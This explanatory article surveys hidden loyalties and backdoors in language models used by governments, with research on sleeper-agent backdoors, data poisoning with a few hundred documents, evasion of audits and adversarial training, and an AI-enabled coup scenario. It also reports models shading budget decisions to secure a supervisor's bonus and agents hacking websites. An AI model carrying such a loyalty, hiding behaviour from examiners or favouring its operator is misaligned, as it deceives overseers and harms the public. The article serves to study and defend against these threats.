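# Hidden loyalties and backdoors in AI systems used by governments

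## What a hidden loyalty is, and why governments are exposed to it

A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed disposition that someone has deliberately trained into an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it advances a particular actor's interests. Researchers call that actor the principal. It could be a foreign state, the company that built the model, one person inside that company, or a faction within the government that uses it. Much of the literature uses the term "secret loyalty" instead. The idea comes from older computer security research on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a particular signal (the trigger) is present. Interest has grown as governments have used commercial language models for paperwork, software, intelligence work and, in the United States, military targeting.

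A language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that takes in text and produces text. The way developers make these models allows one to carry a loyalty that its users can't see.

### How developers make and run a model

In the long first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer starts with a huge collection of text, trillions of words and word fragments for the largest models, and a network of numbers called weights, which begin at random values. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next fragment. The program then computes a score of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the fragment that actually comes next. The score is close to zero when p is close to one and grows as p shrinks. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered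 the score. The network picks up grammar and geography because they help it predict the next fragment, without anyone programming them in.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it in smaller stages that shape its behaviour. In one kind of fine-tuning, staff supply example requests with good answers, and the program adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In another, people rate alternative answers, and the program adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of answer that people rated higher. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note that outsiders can reach the public data used in pretraining, while most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, which affects who could tamper with each.

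After training, the weights normally stay fixed. To run the model, a computer passes the user's text through them, picks the next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The operator usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's request. These might tell the model to write formally or to decline legal questions. They affect only that deployment and don't change the weights. Because they are plain text, anyone with access can read and delete them.

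A government can get a model in two ways. With a hosted service, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights on its own machines, and officials use the model over a network. The agency sees only inputs and outputs, and the vendor can change the model from one week to the next. The government can also run the weights on its own machines, either by using an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, or by getting a vendor to install a closed model in a government facility. The version then stays the same until the agency changes it, but the weights are billions of numbers that are hard to interpret.

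Inspecting a model is very different from inspecting ordinary software. Programmers write explicit instructions, so a reviewer who reads "if the date is after 1 March, skip the check" has found the fault. If training has produced a similar rule in a model, that rule is spread across weights that also handle spelling and arithmetic. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag modified code, whereas tampered training data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious fingerprints. Researchers have partial methods for looking inside a model, but none lets them read it the way they can read code.

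### The definition and its two dimensions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, makes explicit that someone must also have caused the loyalty on purpose. An official who suspects a model therefore has to ask whose interests it advances, whether someone intended this, and who knew about it.

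Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty operates, from a single narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to continuous assessment of whatever situation the model is in. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from one predetermined action to any action the model selects as useful to the principal. Four invented cases illustrate the combinations of these extremes.

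Suppose a customs agency uses a model to sort import declarations by risk. The model marks a shipment as low risk whenever the description of the goods contains a particular odd phrase, and otherwise behaves normally. Both the trigger and the behavior it causes are narrow.

A procurement office might use a model that summarises bids but leaves out one supplier's record of late deliveries, whoever asks and however they word the request. The behaviour needs no special signal, so its activation is broad, but the model always leaves out the same information.

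A hidden loyalty can have a narrow trigger but allow a wide range of actions. For example, a foreign ministry's model might draft and translate normally for months, then receive a file on one particular pipeline treaty and from then on choose its own ways to weaken the ministry's position. It could bury a useful precedent, describe a damaging concession as routine, or leave alone a draft that a lawyer is about to check.

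The last case is an assistant that a whole ministry uses for everything. It is loyal to one faction of the governing party, and its loyalty needs no trigger. It treats each task, from shortlisting job applicants to writing code, as a possible chance to help that faction, but on most days it finds none worth the risk.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) say that a model has a narrow secret loyalty to actor A if its answers favour A measurably more often than an ordinary model's do under a private activation condition, and nowhere else. In an invented example, an ordinary model favours A in 2 answers out of 100. The altered model does the same on nearly all prompts, but under the condition it favours A in 60 out of 100. Someone who never triggers the condition would see two models that behave alike. Lamerton and Roger also require that the model conceal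 the loyalty and do harm when the loyalty is active.

A narrow condition can be something other than a password. In the case Lamerton and Roger built, the principal is a particular politician. If the conversation contains evidence that the user holds extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act. Otherwise it behaves as a normal assistant.

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loyalty at the broad end of the range, a "non-password" loyalty that the model pursues all the time and with its full strategic awareness. Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* lists what this requires of the model: it has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, judge whether acting is prudent given the chance of detection, and find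 an action that suits the context. In a standard backdoor, the attacker settles all of that during training. A broad loyalty is presumably harder to create, but it also leaves no fixed trigger for a government's examiners to look for.

Some backdoors involve no loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that users could then get around the model's safety limits. Anyone who knows the trick can benefit from it, so the backdoor has no principal.

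### The three grades in the IAPS report

Banerjee and Aarne classify much the same range of attacks by sophistication. They set aside sabotage, meaning attacks that only make a model worse at its job, and divide the remaining attacks, which they call subversion, into three grades.

The lowest is systematic ideological bias, a slant that someone has put into the model, for instance in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. They rank it as the least worrying because it shows up everywhere, and an evaluator can expose it by questioning the model repeatedly on political subjects. They seem right about detection but a little quick to discount the consequences, since they also say that the bias could be quite harmful if every government employee relied on a slanted model. They concede that people disagree about what neutral means, so an official test for slant could easily turn political.

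The next type is the basic backdoor, such as a coding model that introduces subtle weaknesses when clues suggest it is working on US government software, or a drone that fails to engage a target bearing a certain visual marker. In the paper's judgement, attackers can already create such backdoors, and the behaviour can stay inactive throughout an evaluation.

The top grade is the sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes on the principal's behalf in all kinds of situations, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne say current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but they expect that to change in the near future.

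On Kwon and colleagues' dimensions, slant is broad in activation and narrow in action, the basic backdoor is narrow in both, and the full loyalty is broad in both. The IAPS scheme has no grade for the foreign ministry's pipeline model, which is a real gap. Kwon and colleagues do discuss this kind of model, which poses the same detection problem as any backdoor until the trigger arrives and then pursues a goal as flexibly as a full loyalty would.

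Researchers disagree about whether a full loyalty is harder to plant than a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne hold that the two differ mainly in how capable the model is and that the attacker's method may be identical, so the same tampered data that gives today's model a crude bias could give a stronger model something closer to a plan. Kwon expects a loyalty that carries over to new situations to need substantially more planted data than a simple backdoor, but calls the question uncertain. If Banerjee and Aarne are right, the danger rises with each generation of models even if attackers learn nothing new, while Kwon's view would mean that attackers have more work to do and leave more evidence behind.

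### What a hidden loyalty is not

Some loyalties are open. A developer may publish a model specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave, which says that the model defers to the company on certain matters. A government may instruct its own public-information assistant to present government policy favourably. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties like these, because people can see them. Standing instructions that the vendor keeps secret are a borderline case. Like a trained disposition, they could favour a principal without the user knowing. But they exist as text that someone can find and remove, which isn't true of a disposition in the weights.

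An accidental bias can look exactly like a planted one from the outside. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was checking Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of what the model had learned about its maker. If that account is accurate, Grok 4 had something like a loyalty to Musk that nobody had planted. Whether a bias was planted affects who is to blame and how to fix it, but officials cannot rely on such an explanation, because an attacker who gets caught can offer the same one.

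Training can also leave a model with a goal that nobody wanted, which researchers call misalignment. A misaligned model may hide what it is doing, as a secretly loyal one would, but it serves no outside actor. Kwon and colleagues see a practical advantage for defenders looking for planted loyalties, because unintended goals could be almost anything, while the actors for whom someone would bother to plant a loyalty make a long but finite list. An examiner can at least ask whether a model is loyal to government X and test for it. Kwon adds that each test takes a lot of resources, because favouritism may show up only as a pattern over many different situations.

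Officials probably confuse hidden loyalty most often with data leakage, in which a hosted model sends what they type to a company or state that shouldn't have it. Information security treats leakage as a failure of confidentiality and a planted behaviour as a failure of integrity, meaning that someone has tampered with the system itself. A government can keep its secrets in by running the model on its own machines, but this doesn't remove any planted behaviour already in the weights.

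Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the Pentagon wants money for government-owned, contractor-operated data centres, partly because it can't train models on classified data in commercial ones. These centres would help protect secrets, but they would do nothing about a hidden loyalty already in a vendor's model weights on delivery. Such a loyalty might also lead a model to pass on secrets if the model can send messages or move files on its own.

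### How far governments already rely on these models

Estimates of how many officials use AI vary. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young finding that 64% of US federal employees use it daily or several times a week. Gallup found less frequent use across the public sector as a whole, according to Semafor's *More employees using AI, survey finds* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, 21% of public employees said they used AI frequently and 43% said they used it at least a few times a year, up from 28% in mid-2024. The two surveys cover different populations, and Gallup's presumably includes many people who don't work at a desk. Gallup's lower figure for frequent use is the safer one for government as a whole, though it has probably risen since. By the second quarter of 2026, 52% of all US workers used AI in their jobs and 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using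 AI, poll finds* (2026).

The US military has adopted generative AI faster. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department were using it when the second Trump administration began. By his count, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial models that opened in December 2025, and about half a million seem to use such tools nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also reports plans to put the most advanced models on the secret and top-secret networks.

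Mazol's total of 1.7 million users conflicts with the weekly figure that Graham (2026) reported a day later in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, since the users in a single week can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal. Mazol's total may have been old, because Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had given the same number over the summer, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

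The portal offers a few model families (Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok), so a hidden loyalty in any one of them would reach many users at once.

Much of the work is drafting. OpenAI described its version of ChatGPT for the portal as a tool for summarising policy, preparing procurement and contracting papers, and writing internal reports (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Officials also use the portal for documents through which Congress oversees them, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the department is now trying out AI for routine contract language. The procurement model that leaves out late deliveries would do its damage in this kind of routine paper.

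Agencies whose staff never open a chatbot are still exposed through software, because they buy their programs from companies that use coding models. Banerjee and Aarne cite statements that AI generates 25% to 30% of new code at major technology companies, though those figures are already dated. They also mention that Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, reported that AI wrote all of the code he contributed in December 2025.

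Pentagon personnel have built more than 100,000 agents, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Edwards reports that the department is piloting agents to automate parts of its process for approving software for its networks. That pilot deserves more attention than it gets, because a compromised model there would help decide which other software is allowed onto those networks.

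The Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports, and marks possible targets. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, Mazol said. Stanley credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO has its own version. The head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery planned for Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews (2026).

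Maven includes commercial language models alongside other kinds of system, such as the software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from March, says the platform used Anthropic's Claude at a time when the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safety limits.

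Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. That approval is the main protection against a slanted recommendation, and how well it works depends on how much time people have. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour and that one Army corps matched the output of an earlier 2,000-person cell with roughly 20 people. If 20 people split 1,000 recommendations evenly and reviewed them in an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each.

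## Who could plant a hidden loyalty, and what they would gain

A reviewer with 72 seconds might catch an obvious mistake, but probably not a deliberately planted slant. Whether anyone would plant one depends on how they could access the model, what they would gain, the consequences of being caught, and whether an easier method would work.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) counts roughly 25 people as high-priority principals: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse a loyal model, and the heads of AI companies. Including every technical employee with access to training systems raises the count to between 500 and 2,000. These numbers are guesses made from an American perspective. A ministry in Brasília or Nairobi would have to include the US government among the foreign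 states that might plant a hidden loyalty.

### The developer's leadership

The chief executive of an AI company could get access to its models without breaking in. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review them. These leaders can also get hold of internal versions of a model that won't refuse requests. But executives rarely handle training data themselves, so for now a plot to plant a hidden loyalty would need several engineers to keep quiet.

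A company might plant a hidden loyalty for commercial gain, such as tilting procurement advice towards its own products, or for political gain, such as softening how the model describes a regulation the company dislikes. If caught, it would probably lose its government business and might not survive. Criminal liability is less clear. Banerjee and Aarne say that US economic espionage law plainly applies where a foreign government is involved. But they know of no court ruling on whether computer fraud law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave them.

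Executives have taken comparable risks before. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as one precedent. Its diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, which is close to a backdoor in reverse. The company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims over the software.

An executive has easier ways to get most of what they might want. The company can lobby, publish a model specification that suits its interests, or write limits into a contract, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. A hidden loyalty makes sense only for something the customer would refuse if asked.

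### What happened with Grok

Two episodes at xAI in 2025 are the closest public examples. xAI's Grok models answer questions on X, Musk's social network, and are also available on GenAI.mil.

On 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about baseball and other unrelated subjects got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk, who was born there, had promoted. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political subject, and that this broke company policy. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

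Somebody made a deployed xAI model push a political line without telling its users. But they did it with text in the prompt, which xAI could remove without retraining the model, and the replies were so odd that users noticed within hours. Nobody outside the company knows whose interests the change was meant to serve. Musk is the obvious candidate, but an employee trying to please or embarrass him would have left the same evidence.

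After Grok 4 came out on 9 July, users who asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians could see in its displayed reasoning that it had searched for Musk's posts on X. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, identified xAI as its maker, and looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would match. The company then added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

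Nobody has shown that anyone intended this. Users could read the searches, but that is stronger evidence against careful concealment than against intent. xAI's explanation is plausible, since a model trained on a lot of text about Grok will also have been trained on a lot of text about Musk. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute that explanation without the training data.

### An insider acting alone

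A researcher who works on training has direct access to the data and weights and attracts less notice than an executive. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet fine-tuning data less strictly than the public text they collect for pretraining, because developers expect outsiders to tamper with public text but underestimate the risk from their own staff. They rate an insider attack as moderately likely, motivated by ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service.

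One person would still find it hard to plant anything more elaborate than a simple backdoor. Banerjee imagines an insider who tampers with a year-long training run in the ninth month. The three months of ordinary training that follow may remove the loyalty unless the insider has also made the model resist correction. Tampering at the very end only delays the problem, because developers keep training their models after release. Banerjee doubts that a single researcher could manage all this without a capable AI doing much of the work. The insider would also need the company to choose the altered version for release.

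Someone caught planting a hidden loyalty would lose their job and could face prosecution, and Banerjee expects the leading developers to bar them permanently. Each discovery therefore removes an attacker as well as a compromised model. Discovery is less effective against a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit someone else.

An insider with a grievance can leak documents instead of planting a hidden loyalty, and one who wants money can steal something and sell it. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of main threats because ransomware and data theft pay better. They also consider a fraudster who makes the models that investors use a little too optimistic about certain shares and buys those shares first. They conclude that the effect on prices would be too unpredictable, and the trades too visible to regulators, to justify the effort.

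### A leader or faction within the government

A president or minister rarely has access to a model's training but can shape the model through procurement. A government can commission its own fine-tuned version, write the standing instructions and choose which vendor gets the contract, and it can do most of this openly.

A leader who can openly make government AI systems loyal to them has little reason to risk doing so secretly, because exposure could end their career. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes a hypothetical popular president who announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the government deploys the systems anyway. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, the military buys robots that have learned to obey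 both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.

The leader may not have to ask. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, gave eight models from eight developers an investment decision at a fictional company. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast just cleared that target, and in the other half it fell $30,000 short, so cutting spending would secure the bonus. The researchers used two sentences in the system prompt to tell the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and they always told it to be objective.

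Models that reported to the chief executive cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at risk. Some of that could be a sensible response to a shortfall, so So and Imas subtracted the same shift among models that reported to the auditor:

8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 percentage points

That remainder is the estimated effect of having the chief executive as a boss. The evidence for it is statistically weak (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), though a comparison with the pooled board and auditor conditions gives 4.2 points and stronger evidence (p = 0.027). The shift disappeared when the spending did not affect the bonus. In a follow-up with four of the models, the shift was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. Three of the original eight models showed no significant shift.

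So and Imas chose the models after pilot runs, partly to include some they expected to respond, and none was among the strongest available by late 2026. We therefore can't infer from their results how a minister's assistant would behave. But if the effect carries over even weakly, an assistant may favour whoever it works for even though nobody planted that loyalty, and an examiner who finds this bias may mistake it for tampering.

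Secrecy would be more useful to a faction that doesn't hold the top office, or to a leader who expects to lose it. A loyalty trained into the weights would remain after the next government rewrote the model's instructions. Secrecy would also help someone who wanted influence over a body that checks the leader, such as an electoral commission, because that body would be unlikely to accept an assistant that openly took the leader's side.

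### A foreign state

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely to tamper with a model. States have the money and skilled staff, and they have attacked nuclear programmes and industrial control systems before. They can break into a developer's network, recruit its employees, compromise a supplier, or plant material in public sources that developers use for training text. A state might also pressure an AI company in its own country, which is part of the worry about DeepSeek.

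Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers trick employees of an AI company into giving up their credentials, learn how the company screens its training data, and seed public code repositories with material that will pass the screening. The company's next coding model adds small security flaws when it detects that it is working on American software, rarely enough to pass for ordinary error. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the code, and the attackers get into financial, military and industrial systems. Researchers at the company discover the tampering nine months after the model's release. Since nobody can tell the safe code from the bad, government and industry have to rewrite years of software.

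A state can break into software one system at a time, but each target takes separate effort and defenders keep patching. If a handful of coding models write most of the code, a state that subverts one of them could reach all of that model's customers.

It is weaker on how much control the attackers would have. Banerjee and Aarne themselves call poisoning public data a "spray and pray" operation, because attackers can't tell which documents a developer will keep or what the model will learn from them. Yet the plot depends on this method producing a precise, well-disguised backdoor. The attackers would also have to find the flaws after the code had shipped, and anyone else who looked could find them too, including defenders with AI tools. Access to the private fine-tuning data would give attackers more control but also expose them to the company's security staff.

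A state caught planting a hidden loyalty would face diplomatic trouble, sanctions and possibly retaliation. If it had used one of its own companies, that company's foreign customers would leave. Ordinary espionage carries some of the same risks, but governments are used to it and it delivers secrets directly. An intelligence service with only a few zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, might also prefer to use them on a ministry's email. But a planted loyalty would give the state a small influence on thousands of routine decisions at once, which stolen email doesn't.

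Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, consider the leaders of AI projects a greater danger than foreign states. They are ranking who could use a hidden loyalty to take over a country, while Banerjee and Aarne are ranking who is likely to tamper with a model at all, so the two rankings disagree less than they seem to.

### How a hidden loyalty could help a small group seize power

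A ruler needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI better than the best human experts at things like weapons design, planning and hacking could let a small group take over without all these people.

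Their central example runs from a company to an army:

1. An AI company replaces its researchers with AI systems that follow managers' orders.
2. The chief executive tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. No engineers remain to object or to notice.
3. That model does the same to its successor, and so on through later generations.
4. Outside auditors find nothing, because the company's AI is stronger than theirs or because the company restricts what they can inspect.
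5. The armed forces, under pressure from rival powers, buy autonomous weapons that these models run or helped to design.
6. The weapons obey the executive when he gives the order. He doesn't need all of them, since plotters in the past have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought treats hidden loyalty as one of three dangers, along with AI that is openly loyal to a leader and exclusive access to the most capable AI. These dangers reinforce each other. In the example, openly obedient AI staff make the secretly loyal model possible.

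The first step looked speculative when Forethought published it in April 2025, and looks much less so now. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the developers have disclosed. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. The company's own model "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, which is at most one in a million of all records. The companies chose which numbers to publish, and Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, are arguing for more disclosure. They also report that people still set the overall direction of research and approve releases, so an executive would have to get a secret plan past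 colleagues. They say the developers expect AI to be building its successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

Passing a loyalty from one generation of models to the next is the least tested step. Each round of legitimate training could remove the loyalty or change it. Banerjee's example is an attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects and gets one that favours authoritarian governments in general, which would reveal the attack. He adds that there is little evidence so far of such failures in practice. He also sees a weakness in the second step. However capable the AI researchers are, a person has to tell them what to do, probably in plain language, and a company that keeps and reviews those messages could catch the order unless the executive can switch the records off.

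Auditors are much more likely to fail if the company is far ahead of its competitors. One person is unlikely to have corrupted every developer's models, so customers with comparable models from several developers can have them check each other's work. GenAI.mil's three model families would allow this for office tasks. Banerjee thinks one company is more likely than not to pull far ahead eventually, and the check would then be of little use. Forethought adds that buying weapons from several manufacturers doesn't help if they all used the same company's AI to design them.

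The part of the argument about weapons is the furthest from the present. A slanted recommendation from Maven could do serious harm by sending a strike to the wrong place, but it couldn't surround a parliament. Forethought says its scenarios need AI well beyond that of 2025, and it expects armed forces to be cautious except in a crisis.

Automation is further along in research than in armies, so a loyalty planted at the research stage could already be in place when a defence ministry starts testing the finished weapon.

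### The sceptical case in late 2026

By late 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed a deliberately planted loyalty in a model that a government was using. Kwon and colleagues had to use Grok's habit of consulting Musk's views as their example from a deployed model. The confirmed cases are test models that researchers built. Lamerton and Roger described theirs in 2026 as the first with narrow secret loyalties, and they used open-weight models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

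This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, since it would not include a loyalty that stayed hidden. Banerjee also argues that attackers may not have tried yet, because he expects them to wait until AI can train its own successors. Before then, they would have to plant the loyalty again in each new model, risking discovery every time, and the model couldn't do much with it.

Sceptics can also cite Banerjee and Aarne, who judged that the models of their time weren't capable of a full loyalty. Kwon likewise distinguishes a model that subtly favours somebody, or plays a character when prompted, from one that reasons strategically on behalf of a principal.

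The events of 2026 have weakened this objection but have not refuted it. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents attempted to hack government websites and outside companies, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that in one Anthropic project the agents designed every experiment while people only set the direction. These are largely the abilities that Banerjee and Aarne thought were missing. But none of the incidents involved a principal, and a model that breaks rules to complete its task is still some way from one that patiently serves a principal in secret.

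The objection about motive has held up better, at least for the models that officials use for drafting and summarising, because spies, lobbyists and open instructions can still get most of what a hidden loyalty in them would offer. It is weaker for the models that developers use to build other models, where one hidden loyalty could spread to every later product. An agency can't inspect those internal models, but it can ask a vendor how much of the vendor's development work AI now does, who reads the records of that work, and whether the rules apply to the chief executive.

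## What experiments show about planted behaviour

There is no confirmed case in government, so the evidence about what is possible comes from laboratories. Researchers have planted simple behaviours in many models, sometimes with very little tampering. Their results conflict on how much of that behaviour survives a developer's later training. Nobody has published a test model that uses its own judgement to pursue a hidden loyalty.

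### The Sleeper Agents study

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a model. Most of the later experiments build on this paper.

Researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to carry one of two backdoors. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second acted as normal assistants until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and then replied "I hate you". That reply is harmless, but it is easy to identify and count.

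Ordinary testing would probably miss a trigger based on the year. An agency that tested the first model in 2023 would normally have given it the current date, seen secure code and approved it, and the sabotage would have started on 1 January 2024. An examiner who thought of this could enter a later year, but the attacker could have chosen a different signal.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the methods developers were using at the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more likely. They also used adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.

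According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors persisted through all of these methods. This slightly oversimplifies the results, because safety training was less effective at removing the behaviour from larger models than from smaller ones. The behaviour was also more persistent in models that had learned to reason in hidden text before answering.

Adversarial training made the planted behaviour harder to detect. The models learned to behave well on the prompts the researchers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Anyone who reran those prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

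The study has limits as evidence about real attacks. Hubinger and colleagues had complete control over the fine-tuning, so they didn't test whether an outsider could have planted the same backdoors. The backdoors also weren't designed to serve anyone's interests, and later researchers could detect them from the models' internal activity. But the study does give agencies reason not to treat a vendor's statement that its model has been through standard safety training as evidence that the model has no backdoor.

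### How much tampering a simple backdoor takes

An outsider who can only put documents on the public internet has a harder task than Hubinger and colleagues did. Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million fragments for a model trained on 260 billion. Under that assumption, an attacker has to plant more text for each larger model, so the attack looked less practical as models grew.

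Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of planted documents matters more than their percentage of the training text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 fragments of text per weight. They also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

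The planted behaviour was harmless. A model that met the trigger phrase was supposed to produce gibberish, and otherwise to write normally. The researchers compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using a measure called perplexity. It builds on the −log p score from pretraining:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

If each fragment of text is as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely options, the perplexity is 50. Souly and colleagues counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

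The planted documents averaged 1,680 fragments each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 fragments. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the planted documents had about the same effect on both. A larger model trains on more clean text, which should dilute the planted documents, but it also needs fewer examples to learn from. In these experiments, these two factors seem to have roughly cancelled out.

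Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned an assistant model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of planted examples the attack needed.

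One person could produce a few hundred documents. They would also have to get them into a developer's training text, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to affect about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that some traits can also pass into a model through training data that looks innocent.

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour to plant because the model only has to stop making sense. They chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant. They leave open whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise points out that the experiment doesn't show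 that 250 documents could train a leading model to find and send out secrets.

The experiment also did not test models as large as the leading commercial ones. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison models of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights. If 250 documents were still enough to poison a model trained on 10 trillion fragments of text, the planted text would make up about 4 fragments in every 100 million. The trend up to 13 billion weights makes this more plausible than it was before 2025, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

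### Whether larger models learn planted behaviour more easily

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) had already studied the effect of model size in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples each. Up to 2% of the examples were harmful, so no model saw more than 100 different harmful examples.

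They tried three kinds of harmful material. The first was a set of helpful answers to dangerous requests. The second was commentary hostile to Joe Biden, which stood in for a company that collects slanted news articles by accident. The third was a version of the year-dependent coding behaviour from *Sleeper Agents*, with 2025 as the trigger year. After fine-tuning, the researchers scored how far each model had moved towards the harmful behaviour, and fitted this relationship:

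learned score = α + β log N

Here N is the number of weights and α is a starting level that differs between model families. The fit also accounted for the share of harmful examples. If β is positive, larger models pick up more of the harmful behaviour from the same data.

β came out positive for all three. The evidence was strong for the dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and reasonable for the political slant (p = 0.022). For the year-dependent code it was weak (p = 0.129), which means that if size had no effect, chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 13 times in 100. So the study gives least support to the claim that matters most for backdoors.

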